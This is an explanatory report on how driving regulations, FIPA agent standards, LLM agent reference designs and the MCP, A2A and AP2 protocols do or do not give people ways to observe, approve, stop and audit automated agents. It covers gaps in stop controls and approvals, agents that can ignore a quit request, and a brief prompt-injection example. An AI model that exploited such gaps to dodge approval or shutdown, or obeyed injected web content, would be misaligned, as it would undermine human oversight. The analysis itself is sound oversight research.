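The required standard of safety still refers to a person, since an automated system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. ISO 26262 instead treats a capable driver as a reason to accept a less rigorously developed part.

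According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale. Vehicles must store safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must report on how their systems perform on the road. This gives officials a slow form of oversight, since an investigator may read the data and have the software corrected a month after a crash that a supervising driver might have prevented.

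The two texts take effect differently. The first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, depends on national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

The second text, UN Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognise one another's approvals. Under the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries concerned have six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect on adoption, about the end of January 2027, which is later than the month or so that UN News expected. As of early December 2026, a carmaker can therefore get UN approval for a lane-keeping system that gives its driver ten seconds to take over, but cannot yet use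 Regulation 185 to get approval for a car with no driver.

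## What did the first standards for software agents say about people?

Rules for driverless vehicles have to assign each of the driver's jobs to somebody or something else. Software agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions, raised a similar problem on ordinary computers in the 1990s. An agent that books a holiday while its user is asleep is also acting without a person in control.

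Companies expected software agents from different makers to interact, which would require common rules. In 1996 a group of these companies founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association registered in Geneva. By January 2000 it had 56 members, including companies and universities, from 17 countries. Its specifications were voluntary, even for members.

### Four things an agent deals with

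*Helping agent technologies get …*, a text from FIPA's first months, describes a drawing of an agent and the four things it may interact with: humans, other agents, other software and the physical world. It identifies the agent's relationships with humans and with other agents as critical for standardisation.

*FIPA's Third Call for Proposals* (Caprile, Mamdani and Nishida, 1997) summarises FIPA's first specifications, which were finished in October 1997. The three binding parts covered managing agents, the language agents use with each other, and connecting agents to other software. Four more parts described example applications, in which people appeared mainly as customers. In one, a "personal assistant" agent would act semi-autonomously for its user, like a secretary. In another, a user asks for a multimedia connection with several other people, and an agent negotiates with the service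 providers' agents for the best deal. The summary does not mention a step where the user approves the price.

Caprile and colleagues then invited proposals for 1998, this time with a section on human-agent interaction. They wanted:

- user profiles with standard entries, such as occupation
- a standard log of the user's behaviour, from which agents could learn
- models of the user's knowledge, habits, plans and intentions
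- links to personal services such as email and news
- a restricted form of natural language in which users and agents could securely exchange intentions

Most of these would help an agent understand its user. None was specifically meant to let the user inspect, approve or stop the agent's actions, although an exchange of intentions could have included approval. Other sections of the call came closer. The network management section included a request for logs of agents' actions, so that engineers could reconstruct faults. The manufacturing section mentioned a dialogue in which users delegate responsibilities, receive notices or give direction when an agent asks for it.

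A home entertainment example from Caprile and colleagues shows how easily a design could leave the user out. A programme that suits the user's tastes starts in an hour and needs over 100 megabytes, but the recorder has only 50 free. They suggested that the agent could delete old or low-priority recordings, record at lower quality, or check whether another agent already had the programme. They did not suggest asking the user, even though deleting a recording could destroy something the user wanted to keep.

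### The platform and its manager

FIPA (2000) set out the rules for managing agents in an updated version of its 1998 specification. Agents run on a platform, which consists of one or more machines, their operating system and supporting software. Each platform provides three services:

- The directory facilitator works like the yellow pages. Agents can advertise services in it and search for others. It does not guarantee that the entries are accurate, and it cannot control any agent's life cycle.
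- The message transport service carries messages between agents, including those on different platforms.
- The agent management system keeps the register of agents, creates and deletes them, and decides whether agents from elsewhere may join.

Each platform must have exactly one management system, even if the platform spans many machines. An agent must register with this system to get a valid identifier and permission to use the message service.

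FIPA described this component as exerting "supervisory control" over access to the platform and its use. The supervisor is a person in Sheridan and Hennessy's account of supervisory control, but in FIPA's model it is software that other agents send messages to as they would to any other agent.

### From creation to shutdown

Suppose a travel company runs a platform with an agent that books holidays. The management system creates and registers the agent, which then becomes active. The agent finds three hotel agents through the directory and requests their prices. It can put itself in a waiting state until they reply, but only the management system can wake it. While it waits, the message service stores or forwards its incoming messages.

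Either the agent or the management system can suspend the agent's work, but only the management system can resume it, so the platform can pause an agent and keep it from restarting itself.

Some agents can also move between platforms. The booking agent might move to a hotel chain's computers to search its database more quickly. Only the agent can initiate a move, but the management system oversees it, and the agent cannot resume running until a management system allows it.

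An agent can be terminated in two ways. One is "quit", a graceful termination that lets the agent finish or tidy up its work. Every agent must support this function but can ignore the request. If the booking agent has paid for flights but not for a hotel, it might keep running until it has booked the hotel too.

"Destroy" is a forceful termination that only the management system can initiate. The agent cannot ignore it, because the management system can instruct the underlying platform to terminate the agent, much as an operating system can close a frozen program. The management system may also destroy an agent that ignores a request to quit, but FIPA did not specify how long it should wait first or what should happen to unfinished work. Destroying the booking agent would prevent further purchases, but the customer would still have flights and no hotel.

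### Who can use the off-switch?

FIPA required a way to shut down an agent that does not cooperate, but gave control of the shutdown to a software component. The specification does not require a person to control that component. It mentions human users only as possible owners of an agent and as one of the things an agent may have access to, along with external software and communications facilities.

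People can still terminate an agent indirectly, through another agent. An agent may ask the management system to terminate another, and the system refuses if the requester is not authorised. FIPA let the platform's developers decide whom to authorise. Under the standard, one developer could give an administrator a console with a "terminate" button, whose software would send the request as an agent, while another could rely entirely on automatic rules, such as destroying any agent that uses too much memory.

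FIPA messages identify their sender, as JAUS messages do, but the sender is always an agent. A termination request from an administrator's console would have the same format as one from a scheduling program.

The switch is also limited to one platform, because each management system has authority only over its own. If the booking agent moves to the hotel chain's computers, the travel company's management system can apparently no longer destroy it. The company would have to send a request to the chain's management system, which might not recognise the company's authority.

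Users often want to stop a task without shutting down the agent. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) reviews FIPA's standard conversations, which are fixed sequences of messages for purposes such as requests and auctions. An agent can cancel most types of conversation it starts, but not subscriptions or proposals. FIPA did not fully specify the effects of cancelling, and an agent can't cancel a step that is already complete. The designer would have to add a refund procedure for customers who change their minds after the agent has paid.

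Designers could also build in an approval gate. Poslad pointed out that one conversation can contain another, so an agent might have to get authorisation from another authority before it carries out a request. For example, the booking agent could send the customer's personal assistant the total price and wait for consent before paying. FIPA's specifications allowed but did not require this.

FIPA defined about twenty message types, including "request", "agree" and "refuse", but according to Poslad, it had none for permitting or prohibiting actions. A manager would need such messages to authorise access to parts of a system. "Accept proposal" and "reject proposal" come closest, but they work only if the agent first makes a proposal.

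Agents were also difficult to monitor, because FIPA defined the meaning of a message by the sender's beliefs and intentions and assumed that agents were sincere. Poslad cites critics who objected that nobody could verify from outside whether an agent was sincere. A supervisor reading a log could see that an agent had reported a room as booked, but not whether the agent's internal records agreed.

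In a 2003 internet survey, Poslad found 80 projects that reported using FIPA's model. Tests in 1999 and 2001 showed that three open-source toolkits could work together after minor changes, but those tests covered communication between platforms and had little bearing on whether a person could follow or stop an agent. Developers on an early European project complained of limited support for monitoring and debugging. Toolkit makers later added diagnostic and visualisation tools to address this, so operators relied on particular products, rather than the standard, for much of their view of the agents.

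### Every agent has an owner

FIPA required every agent to have at least one owner, which could be an organisation or a human user. This requirement is the specification's most direct link between an agent and someone who might be held responsible for its actions. If a booking agent charges the wrong credit card, the customer needs to know whom to contact.

The rule is weaker in practice than it sounds. An agent's entry in the management system's register has a field for its owner, but the field is optional and accepts any text, such as "Sales". FIPA's sample registration contains the agent's name, address and state, but no owner. The specification also gives owners no particular powers, such as a reserved command for stopping an agent or a right to see what it has done.

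In August 2000, FIPA made every field in these entries optional, including the agent's name, so that agents could use partly completed entries as search queries. The optional ownership field therefore does not show that FIPA thought ownership unimportant, but it does allow an agent to register without disclosing who owns it.

### What happened to the specification about people

FIPA produced a specification on human-agent interaction. Chiariglione invited comments on a draft in *FIPA 98 specification* (1998), and *Results of Durham* (Chiariglione, 1998) lists version 1.0 among the results of the October meeting. FIPA planned a year of field trials, then a version 2.0 in October 1999. It usually considered the version that followed such trials the stable one (FIPA, 1998).

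FIPA declared the specification obsolete in August 2000. Its catalogue entry describes the contents only as interfaces for human-agent interaction and lists its successor as "None" (FIPA, 2001). FIPA replaced the 1998 part on agent management with the specification described above. The parts on agent mobility and the ontology service, which supplies shared vocabularies, also have successors, but FIPA named none for the part on security.

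| 1998 part | Status in 2001 | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent management | Obsolete | Yes |
| Agent mobility | Obsolete | Yes |
| Ontology service | Obsolete | Yes |
| Human-agent interaction | Obsolete | None |
| Agent security management | Obsolete | None |

A planned part on manufacturing was among the drafts open for comment in 1998, but it does not appear among that year's published specifications in FIPA's catalogue.

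FIPA's *Obsolete Status* (2001) defines an obsolete specification as one "identified unnecessary to the FIPA standard", perhaps because of changes in technology or in other standards. It also allows FIPA to revive one later. Members may have lost interest in the human-agent part, found the technology out of date, or decided to leave user interfaces to each application, but the catalogue gives no reason specific to that part. The security part also became obsolete, so the listing is especially weak evidence that FIPA thought people did not matter.

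FIPA also continued to work on human-agent interaction and security. Its later specification for travel assistants has a section on the human-agent interface, and a FIPA newsletter reports that its security committee planned a new specification. FIPA became part of the engineering association IEEE in 2005. In 2007, Poslad described a working group that was proposing extra message types for communication between agents and humans.

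In 2001, FIPA's agent management specification gave developers detailed rules for how software should supervise agents, but no current FIPA specification was devoted to how people should interact with them.

### The Army's reference model

Researchers at Drexel University and the US Army took a different approach with the Agent Systems Reference Model. Dugan, Modi and colleagues presented it in 2006 in *A Reference Model for Agent-Based Command and Control Systems*. A reference model is more abstract than a reference architecture. It supplies common terms and identifies the functions that systems of a certain kind may have, and several architectures can follow from it.

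The researchers derived the model from existing agent frameworks by examining their source code, observing the programs while they ran, and grouping what they found into general functions. *Development and Specification of a Reference Model for Agent-Based Systems*, by Regli, Mayk and Dugan, reports that the analysis covered more than a dozen frameworks. This method makes a model realistic, but it also tends to reproduce the omissions of the software it describes. If few frameworks in 2006 had approval gates, the analysis would probably not have identified approval as a common function.

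This model gives people a clearer role than FIPA's management specification does. Dugan and colleagues include "supervisory command and control" among its functions, which covers creating agents, terminating them and inspecting their state. Both human operators and other agents can give an agent instructions. The logging function must also let "a human user or agent" read the records. Those records would be more useful than an off-switch to an operator investigating the wrongly charged credit card.

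In each case, though, an agent can take the person's place, so a system in which one agent gives all the orders and another reads all the logs would fit the model. NASREM and JAUS had made human and automatic commanders interchangeable in much the same way.

The model is also much less binding than FIPA's specification. Dugan and colleagues say that it makes "few prescriptions" about whether or how a system implements each function, and that some systems may lack some of them, so even termination is optional.

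| | FIPA agent management (2000) | Agent Systems Reference Model (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the system be able to stop an agent? | Yes, by force if necessary | No, but termination is one of the functions described |
| Who can give the order? | The management system, possibly at another agent's request | Human operators or other agents can give instructions |
| Can a person read a log of events? | Not covered | Yes, if the system has logging, though an agent may read it instead |
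| Does a person have to be involved? | No | No |

Dugan and colleagues illustrated the model with military command, which they divided into observing, deciding and acting. An intelligence officer manages the analysis of the battlefield, and another officer supervises the planning. For the last stage, targeting, they list the steps "Detect", "Decide" and "Deliver" but name no supervising officer. They intended this as a case study of how agents might exchange information, not as a rule for using weapons. But an engineer who used it as a template would have to find out from another document who approves the target.

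## Do reference designs for language-model agents include human oversight?

FIPA's agents mostly followed rules that programmers had written. A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose each action, carries out that action with ordinary software and returns the result to the model. The user states a goal in a sentence or two, and the model works out the steps. Neither the user nor the developer knows exactly what those steps will be, so preventing a bad step requires a way to see it before the agent takes it.

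### AutoGPT asked for permission by default

AutoGPT, originally spelled Auto-GPT, helped make such agents widely known. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* dates its release to 30 March 2023 and names its creator as Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a games and software company.

The survey *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) reproduces the instructions that AutoGPT sent to its language model. They include the sentence "Your decisions must always be made independently without seeking user assistance", and their list of constraints also includes "No user assistance". The model could choose from 20 commands, such as searching Google, deleting a file, running a program, starting another agent and sending a tweet, but none of them let it ask the user a question.

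The software around the model did ask the user for approval before running commands. According to *Auto GPT*, the project's early instructions, the user could type "y" to authorise one command, "y -N" to authorise the next N commands, or "n" to exit, or could write feedback. If the model proposed a tweet with the wrong price, the user could point out the mistake before anyone else saw it. The model also had to give its reasoning, its plan and a criticism of its own work with each command. The user could use these to judge the command, but they were only the model's own account.

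In Baum and Laux's terms, this put the user in the loop. Typing "y -50" weakened the user's control considerably, because the user was approving commands the model had not yet chosen.

AutoGPT's "continuous mode", which users could turn on with a single option, removed the human approval step. The documentation says this mode is "NOT recommended" and warns that the agent may run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise. Users could still limit the number of steps or press Ctrl+C to stop the program. AutoGPT also kept activity and error logs and, by default, let the agent read and write files only in its own folder.

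### Two outlines of an agent's mind

Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, described an agent as a language model with planning, memory and tools added. The agent plans by breaking a task into smaller goals and reviewing earlier mistakes. Its memory consists of the text the model can currently process and an external store it can search. Its tools are programs the model can call, such as a calculator or a search engine. None of these components is for a supervisor, though a person can help break up the task during planning.

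Some of Weng's examples did involve the user. GPT-Engineer, which writes whole computer programs, first asked questions about what the user wanted. In the sample conversation, the user describes a video game, tires of the questions and tells the software to make its own assumptions. It then writes the code without consulting the user again.

In another example, researchers asked a chemistry agent to synthesise known chemical weapons. It accepted four of eleven requests and refused the other seven, five of them only after a web search. Weng mentions no person who had to approve a synthesis. She ended her survey with three limitations of agents, none of them about supervision: how much text they can process, how well they plan, and how reliably they produce usable output.

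Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), a framework that Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton published later in 2023, drew on older computer models of human thought. It has three main parts:

- memory, divided into a working memory and long-term stores for past events, facts and skills
- actions, which are either internal, such as reasoning or retrieving a memory, or external, such as moving a robot, using a website or talking to someone
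- a decision cycle, in which the agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out

CoALA treats people mainly as dialogue partners who can give the agent instructions or answer its requests for help. Other agents can do the same. The decision cycle has no step where the agent waits for a person's consent, so it consults someone only if it chooses to or its developer adds a rule requiring it to.

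### The reference architecture of Lu and colleagues

In *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, set out to describe the architecture of a whole system. They first released the architecture in 2023, basing it on 57 studies of agents and on their own projects. This method risks copying the gaps in existing agents, as with the Army's Agent Systems Reference Model.

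| Part | What it does | Where a person appears |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction engineering | Works out the user's goal and writes prompts for the model | States the goal and confirms it |
| Memory | Keeps the current context and a history of events | Only as a source of data, such as prompts and clicks |
| Planning | Produces one plan or several alternatives, then revises them | May give feedback on the plan |
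| Execution engine | Carries out tasks, tracks them, and finds or creates tools and other agents | May hire specialised agents in a marketplace |
| Responsible AI plugins | Assess risk, filter data, keep records and explain results | May read the records and explanations |
| AI models | Supply the language model or models | Chooses the model, as the developer |

The confirmation step matters most with what Lu and colleagues call a proactive goal creator. This component uses screen recordings, mouse clicks or eye movements to predict what the user wants, so it may propose a goal the user hasn't stated. After the user confirms the goal, the software generates the prompts automatically.

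Human feedback next appears in planning, where it is called "human reflection". It is one of three ways to improve a plan. The agent can also criticise its own plan, or ask another agent or model to do so. A designer can choose either of these alternatives and still follow the architecture, without requiring a person to see the plan.

Guardrails are a layer of software between the language model and everything else. In a travel-booking agent, an input guardrail might remove a passport number before the model sees it. An execution guardrail could compare a proposed payment with lists of permitted and prohibited actions, and an intermediate guardrail could check whether the next step should go ahead at all. Other guardrails screen the agent's retrieved documents and its answers. Lu and colleagues describe guardrails that automatically refuse, alter or replace something, but do not mention guardrails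 that ask a person, which a designer could also build.

The recording function is more thorough. A "black box recorder" records the inputs, outputs and intermediate data of every component, including the guardrails, along with the time and place. Lu and colleagues suggest keeping this data in a log that nobody can alter, and want developers to share it with the people concerned. If the travel agent paid for the wrong hotel, an investigator could use the data to find out whether the model chose badly or a search tool returned the wrong address. A separate "explainer" describes the agent's limits and the reasons for its results, though Lu and colleagues caution that such explanations are hard to verify.

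Lu and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how optional these safeguards are. They introduce them as patterns that designers "can" adopt as plugins, but later list the plugins among an agent's fundamental components. They describe the architecture's purpose as facilitation, which suggests they meant to guide designers rather than bind them.

### What two mapped agents can show

To evaluate the architecture, Lu and colleagues compared it with two existing agents. MetaGPT organises several agents like the staff of a software company. HuggingGPT divides a request into tasks and picks a specialised AI model for each. For each component of the architecture, Lu and colleagues noted whether and how each agent implemented it. They concluded that the architecture was "complete and usable" because they could map both agents onto it.

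The comparison has no entry for human reflection, the one pattern that lets a person revise the plan, so it provides no evidence about that pattern. MetaGPT had guardrails but no black box recorder, and HuggingGPT had a recorder but no guardrails, although Lu and colleagues credit both agents with patterns "including guardrails, black box recorder, explainer". MetaGPT's guardrails were constraints that each role had to follow, which sound more like instructions to the model than a separate layer that checks what it does.

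A mapping like this can show that an architecture's vocabulary is broad enough to describe particular agents. It also reveals differences between them, such as HuggingGPT's lack of long-term memory. It cannot show that the vocabulary is complete, because the comparison would miss any function absent from both the template and the two agents. It also cannot show whether a guardrail works, or whether designers who use the template build safer agents than those who don't.

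AutoGPT, which Lu and colleagues cite in their introduction, would have been a harder test of their architecture. AutoGPT's users could authorise a single command or exit at each step. In the architecture, human reflection covers feedback on a plan, which is close to authorising a command but not the same. The architecture has no component for exiting.

### From patterns to an evaluation method

The same group developed its planning options into a catalogue of 18 reusable designs, *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024). Its version of human reflection is more demanding than before. The agent shows its plan and reasoning logs to the user or an outside expert, who suggests changes, and it keeps revising the plan until that person approves. In another pattern, the agent produces several choices at each step, and users can confirm them one by one.

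Liu and colleagues wrote that a plan "should be reviewed", but accepted the agent itself or another agent as the reviewer. They expected human review to capture people's preferences better and let people challenge mistakes early. The drawbacks they listed included biased or vague feedback and the overhead of repeated rounds of feedback, but not approval fatigue.

The catalogue cites three uses of the pattern, which are a robot that takes human feedback to recognise objects, a system in which users and agents argue over a decision, and a recommender that learns from users' reactions. None of its descriptions of these uses includes a person approving a plan before the agent carries it out. The catalogue's 18 patterns include guardrails but not the recorder, the explainer or a stop control.

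In *AgentArcEval*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapted an established software review method to evaluate agent designs. Reviewers write short scenarios and ask how the design would respond. Each scenario states who or what triggers an event, the conditions, the desired response and how to measure it. They provide one sample scenario for each of eleven qualities: accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability.

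Human oversight is not one of the eleven, but parts of it appear under other headings. In the safety scenario, a user may notice dangerous behaviour, and the agent should then halt the operation or alert people. In the contestability scenario, users can reject a result, correct it or request a human review. The availability scenario groups "user interventions" with tool failures and bad data as abnormal conditions that disrupt the agent's work, but it also lists asking a human for help as one way to recover.

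Lu and colleagues tried the method on Luna, an assistant that gives Australian tax professionals advice with references to the law. They began with a voluntary national safety standard and noted from it the need to "enable human control or intervention". The seven qualities they then chose with Luna's developers did not include human control or safety. They did include contestability, which covered part of the need through a target that tax experts review and resolve every disputed answer within 48 hours.

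The review did improve oversight in some ways. Luna's earlier design did not support observability, so the reviewers added a layer to log every query, answer and piece of feedback. They also set a target that at least 95 per cent of users understand Luna's explanations. A developer could test this with a sample of users, but Lu and colleagues did not report doing so. Their evaluation was qualitative, and two of Lu's co-authors worked for Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna.

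Luna may also need less control than other agents because it advises a professional, who decides whether to use the advice. The missing quality would be a much more serious problem in an agent that filed tax returns itself.

### Five planes outside the model

By 2026 some designers had stopped relying on the agent to regulate itself. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposed a separate system that checks what a company's agents do. It decides whether an action the model proposes may go ahead, but does not try to make the model honest or accurate.

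One of the five planes, the reasoning plane, makes that decision. Despite its name, it is a program that applies the company's rules, separate from the language model. The other four planes enforce the decision through equipment companies already have: network controls, identity systems, checks on the computer running the agent, and limits on data. If the rules require approval from a plane that cannot perform its function, the action does not proceed.

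The reasoning plane evaluates the agent's whole plan and its earlier actions in the session. Reading a confidential file and emailing a customer may each be acceptable, but together they could leak the file, which a check on each action alone would miss.

The plane also considers who delegated the task. Suppose a manager may read files, edit them and send emails. She gives a planning agent permission to read files and send emails, and it gives a second agent permission only to read. The second agent's authority is the intersection of the three sets:

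{read, edit, email} ∩ {read, email} ∩ {read} = {read}

If a malicious web page leads the second agent to try to email a file, the system blocks the email regardless of what the page says. Unlike NASREM, this system records the full chain of delegation, but Tallam allows a service or another agent, as well as a person, to start that chain.

The system can intervene at seven points, from the forming of a plan to the sealing of the record. It has six kinds of intervention besides letting the action through:

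- pause the agent until a condition is met
- escalate the decision to a higher authority
- narrow the agent's permissions
- modify the proposed action
- defer the action until something else has happened
- roll back to an earlier state and reverse the effects where possible

The architecture handles human approval through escalation. It requires a mechanism that can suspend the agent and wait for an answer, but the answer may come from a person, an agent with more authority or an automatic workflow. Tallam defines what the system must be able to do but not when it must do it, so a company whose rules never escalate anything to a person could still follow the architecture.

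A human approver can choose any of the six interventions, such as letting an agent continue with fewer permissions, rather than only answering yes or no. Tallam also ties approval to what an action can achieve, not to its name. If a rule covers only "send external email", an agent might share a link with an outsider instead. A rule for any transfer of data outside the company would cover both.

The system must keep a record of each decision, including the rules that produced it and whether each plane enforced it. In a test with simulated records, a basic method of linking them detected 88.2 per cent of deletions. It missed those at the end of the log, where no later record referred to the missing one. Periodic signed confirmation of the latest record raised detection to 100 per cent. In Tallam's test of 5,000 random chains of delegation, the program calculated the agent's authority correctly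 every time.

These tests used a simulated agent and simulated planes, with no human approvers. Tallam acknowledges that the architecture does not specify how to present a request to a person, and that a flood of requests without context would lead people to rubber-stamp them. Tallam's proposed measures include the share of actions sent to people, which a company should keep within a target range, but Tallam does not suggest a figure.

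### How the designs compare

The table covers only what a person can do. "Required" means the design includes the function regardless of what the developer or user chooses, and "optional" means they can leave it out or turn it off. An agent's memory counts as a record only if the design makes it available to people.

| Design | Observing | Approving | Changing | Stopping | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
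| AutoGPT (2023) | Required | Optional, on by default | Optional, on by default | Required | Required |
| Planning, memory and tools outline (2023) | Absent | Absent | Optional, when breaking up the task | Absent | Absent |
| CoALA (2023) | Absent | Absent | Optional, through dialogue | Absent | Absent |
| CSIRO reference architecture (2023) | Optional | Required for the goal, absent for actions | Optional | Absent | Optional |
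| Pattern catalogue (2024) | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent | Optional, for agents' votes |
| AgentArcEval (2025) | Optional | Absent | Optional, after the result | Optional | Optional |
| Five-plane architecture (2026) | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional, in reply to an escalation | Required |

AutoGPT scores well partly because it was a working program, so its developers had to decide what happened when a user pressed a key. The other designs didn't need to specify such details.

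### Omitted, or left to the product?

One defense of these designs is that they describe how an agent reasons, and that supervision belongs to the product around it. This fairly describes Weng's outline and CoALA. AutoGPT shows that the division can work, since its model was instructed not to consult anyone while the surrounding program asked for permission at every step. Liu and colleagues wrote that agents acting on someone else's behalf need a thorough analysis of governance, but they explicitly limited their catalogue to how agents pursue goals and make plans.

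The reply is less convincing for the 2023 reference architecture. Lu and colleagues criticised earlier frameworks for lacking "system-level thinking", and gave accountability as a reason for writing a new one. Their design goes well beyond how an agent thinks, and includes user dialogue, marketplaces and tamper-proof logs. A developer could reasonably expect such a template to include a way for a person to stop the agent.

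Adding supervision later also poses a practical difficulty, because few agent systems let outside software inspect a plan as it forms. A product can easily put a check before a single action because, as Tallam notes, every agent system has a point at which it calls a tool. It can ask the user whether to send an email, but may be unable to show that the email is the last of six steps that together give away a customer list.

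The designs of 2023 and 2024 omitted a stop control, but Lu and Liu and their colleagues included approval as an option. Making approval optional is easier to defend than leaving out a stop control. An agent that only searches a library catalogue doesn't need consent for every search, and a template that required it would probably encourage users to approve without reading. But nearly every agent could need to be stopped, and FIPA had already required a way to do that in 2000.

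Tallam, who belongs to a Cloud Security Alliance working group on the subject, wants a standard way for outside software to intercept an agent's plan. A product could then supervise planning no matter which agent it used, much as protocols such as MCP and A2A let developers connect agents to tools and to one another.

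## What do agent protocols make compulsory?

Today's agent protocols standardise less than the interface Tallam wants. They fix the messages an agent exchanges with a tool, another agent or a shop, but do not expose the agent's plan. Three of them can together cover an online purchase. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets it pay. All three use capitalised words such as MUST for binding requirements, and MCP and A2A adopt Bradner's definitions of those words, so a reader can check how much each protocol requires.

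### MCP recommends a person who can refuse

MCP has three kinds of participant. The host is the application a person works in, such as a chat program or coding assistant, and it runs the language model. A server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or deleting a file. A client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with a server.

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. When the model chooses one, the client sends a tool call, a message containing the tool's name and inputs, such as "get_weather" and "New York". The server runs the tool and returns the result. The tool call has no field to show whether a person approved it.

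Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July 2026, uses SHOULD rather than MUST when it recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". Clients also SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the inputs before sending them. A host can therefore conform without ever asking anyone, if it has a valid reason.

The overview in the first version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) sounds stricter, stating that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, the same page gives "must" its binding meaning only in capitals, and here the word is in lower case. The page also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Both passages were still in the overview in July 2026.

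The recommendation about refusing tool calls has not changed since the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). The wording is the same in Model Context Protocol (2025), the version of March 2025, and in the version of November 2025. Two other changes do affect the user:

- Servers gained a way to ask the user questions through the host, called elicitation. A server can use it to hold a deletion until the user confirms. Since July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the server answers the tool call with "input required", and the client repeats the call with the user's reply.
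- The maintainers are phasing out "sampling", in which a server borrows the host's language model. The overview tells users to approve every sampling request, again with a lower-case "must". The suggested replacement is for servers to contact a model provider directly, which leaves the host's user nothing to approve.

Model Context Protocol (2025) makes consent compulsory in one situation. A proxy server, which connects clients to an outside service, MUST obtain the user's consent for each client. This prevents an attacker from getting into the user's account without approval. However, the user approves only the application that wants to connect, not each tool call it makes afterwards.

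### A2A can pause a task, but cannot be sure of stopping it

Google released A2A in April 2025. It lets one agent, the client, send a task to another, the server, which may belong to a different company. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, the client gets a description of the server, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the server's tools, memory or plan.

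Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the states, which fall into three groups:

| Group | States | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | The agent has received the task or is carrying it out |
| Interrupted | Input required, authorisation required | The agent is waiting for information or permission |
| Terminal | Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | The task is over |

"Input required" is for missing information. In an example from the A2A specification, a user asks for a flight, and the agent pauses the task to ask where the user is flying from and to. The client replies using the same task number. The reply has the role "user", but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines this role as the client, so a program can answer. The client's software determines whether a person sees the question. In the agent framework described in AG2's *Advanced*, the question goes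 to a function that the developer writes. The sample function shows a fixed prompt and waits for someone to type a reply.

"Authorisation required" is closer to an approval gate. The uses given in the specification include getting human approval before an agent takes a destructive action. An agent that uses this state MUST normally explain what it needs. The client can then ask a person, another agent or a service. If the client is itself working for another agent, it can pause its own task too, and the request can pass up the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide.

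These rules apply only once an agent decides to ask for approval. A2A does not require an agent to pause before a destructive action, and it leaves open what an approval means. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on agent identity, quotes a draft addition to the A2A specification. Under the draft, A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Agents also must not assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task, unless a separate rule allows it.

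Products can also misreport an agent's request for authorisation. Corti, an AI company, offers A2A through two interfaces, and one of them reports "authorisation required" as "failed", with an explanatory message. A client that checks only the state would record a failure when the agent was waiting for permission.

Every A2A server must support a cancel request, but according to the specification "success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished, or the agent may not support cancelling at that stage. FIPA's "destroy" command, which an agent could not ignore, worked only within one platform, whereas an A2A client often has no control over the computers that run the other agent.

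### AP2 requires a signature

Google published AP2 in 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- the shopping agent, which finds products and places the order
- the merchant
- the merchant's payment processor
- the credential provider, which supplies the payment details
- the trusted surface, a screen where the user gives consent

AP2's trusted surface, which shows users what they are signing, MUST run on predictable code with no language model. The protocol treats any agent as a potential attacker, so an agent cannot fill this role.

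Consent takes the form of mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may make this purchase, and a payment mandate shows the credential provider and payment processor that the agent may pay for it.

When the buyer is present, the process works like this:

1. The merchant signs the final order and sends it to the shopping agent.
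2. The agent passes the order to the trusted surface, which displays it.
3. The buyer approves, producing two signed mandates. Each is tied to the order by a hash, a short code calculated from the order's contents. A changed price would produce a different hash.
4. The credential provider MUST verify the payment mandate before it releases payment details.
5. The merchant MUST verify the checkout mandate, including the hash, before it completes the sale.

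A buyer who will be absent signs "open" mandates containing limits. Worldline, a payments company, gives the example of a shopper who wants trainers from a certain shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the trainers go on sale, the agent signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant MUST check the order against the shopper's limits. In Baum and Laux's terms, the absent buyer has only anticipatory control, whereas a buyer who is present is in the loop.

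AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The agent MUST NOT reuse one unless the previous attempt was rejected, which should prevent it from buying the same thing twice. This second rule relies on the agent to obey it, even though AP2 otherwise treats agents as potential attackers.

Instead of the buyer's own signature, a merchant may accept one from an agent provider on a list of trusted companies. The merchant then relies on the provider's assurance that the buyer consented. One company may also perform several or all of the five roles.

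### Buying a pair of boots

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for hiking boots under €150, delivered by Friday. The assistant uses a shop's MCP tools to search the catalogue and fill a basket. It arranges delivery with a courier's agent through A2A, then pays through AP2.

| Point in the purchase | What the customer could do | Who guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds boots to the basket | Refuse the tool call | The product, because MCP only recommends it |
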